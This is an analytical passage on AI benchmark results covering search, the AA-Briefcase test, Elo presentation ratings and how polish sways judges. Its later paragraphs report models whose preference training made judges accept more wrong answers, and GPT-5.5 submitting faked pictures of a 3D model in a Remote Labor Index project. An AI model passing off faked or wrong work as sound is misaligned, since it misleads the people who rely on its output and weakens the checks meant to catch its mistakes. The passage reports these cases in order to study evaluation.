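A model that can search the web can answer a question without having stored the fact. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools improved accuracy on Google's test. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%. When the same model failed to answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly from memory, it gave a wrong answer about half the time. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between these results doesn't measure the effect of search. But search clearly lets models answer many questions about rare facts that they could not answer from memory.

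A model with search has to find, read and combine sources instead of remembering facts. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test of these skills. Models receive hundreds of files for each task, including emails, meeting transcripts and data, and have to produce documents such as financial models and board presentations. The better models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions, but about 40% of those that needed information from five or more files. The information was available in both cases, so many of the errors did not come from missing knowledge, and a model with search can still write a fluent report that overlooks an important email.

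### Whether polish has a ceiling

The ceiling argument assumes that presentation is almost as good as it can be. This is nearly true of grammar, where we can count the remaining errors, but we have no similar way to tell when a slide or an explanation can't be improved.

AA-Briefcase measures correctness and polish separately. A checklist tests whether the work follows the instructions and reaches the right conclusions. For presentation, a judge compares two models' work and picks the more professional-looking one. These choices produce an Elo rating, as in chess. On the standard scale, a model rated d points above another should win with probability

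p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons. The scale has no top score, so the best model of one year can lose to one with better presentation the next. For the same reason, a rating cannot show how close a model is to the best possible presentation.

In the first results, from June 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed the most checks but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Weak and strong models alike often made formatting errors, so presentation in this broader sense was still far from perfect. The models with the highest presentation ratings looked at their finished pages far more often than others did. Fable 5 did so 21 times per task on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about once in ten tasks. This suggests, but does not prove, that good layout depends partly on checking one's work, which a model does not learn to do just by learning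 to write well-formed sentences.

Presentation does not always improve from one generation to the next, either. On the same test, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the checklist and the quality of its analysis but worse on presentation, where Sol still led all other models. OpenAI describes Astra as its best model for well-laid-out slides, and the company's own design tests show a small gain, from 47.4% to 50.0%. Whether presentation improved therefore depends on who is judging and what they ask for. In either case, substance improved at least as clearly as presentation did.

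Persuasiveness is different because a text can persuade by being right or by hiding that it is wrong. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the models could already write grammatical English before preference training, but judges accepted many more of their wrong answers after it. The models' ability to persuade could therefore still improve after their grammar had levelled off. An answer can at most convince every reader, but a model could approach that limit without becoming more accurate.

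How much polish matters also depends on what a judge can check. Suppose that a judge chooses between a right answer and a better-written wrong one, and that

log-odds of choosing the right answer = visible difference in correctness − difference in polish

If the right answer leads by 2 in visible correctness and the wrong answer leads by 1 in polish, the judge chooses the right answer 73% of the time. If the question is too hard for the judge to see any difference in correctness, the figure falls to 27% for the same two answers. As models take on work that fewer people can check, polish could therefore influence more decisions even while the work gets better.

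The Remote Labor Index, for example, tested replacing its human judges with AI judges that had been adjusted to agree with people about older models. The AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's work nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, though they ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.
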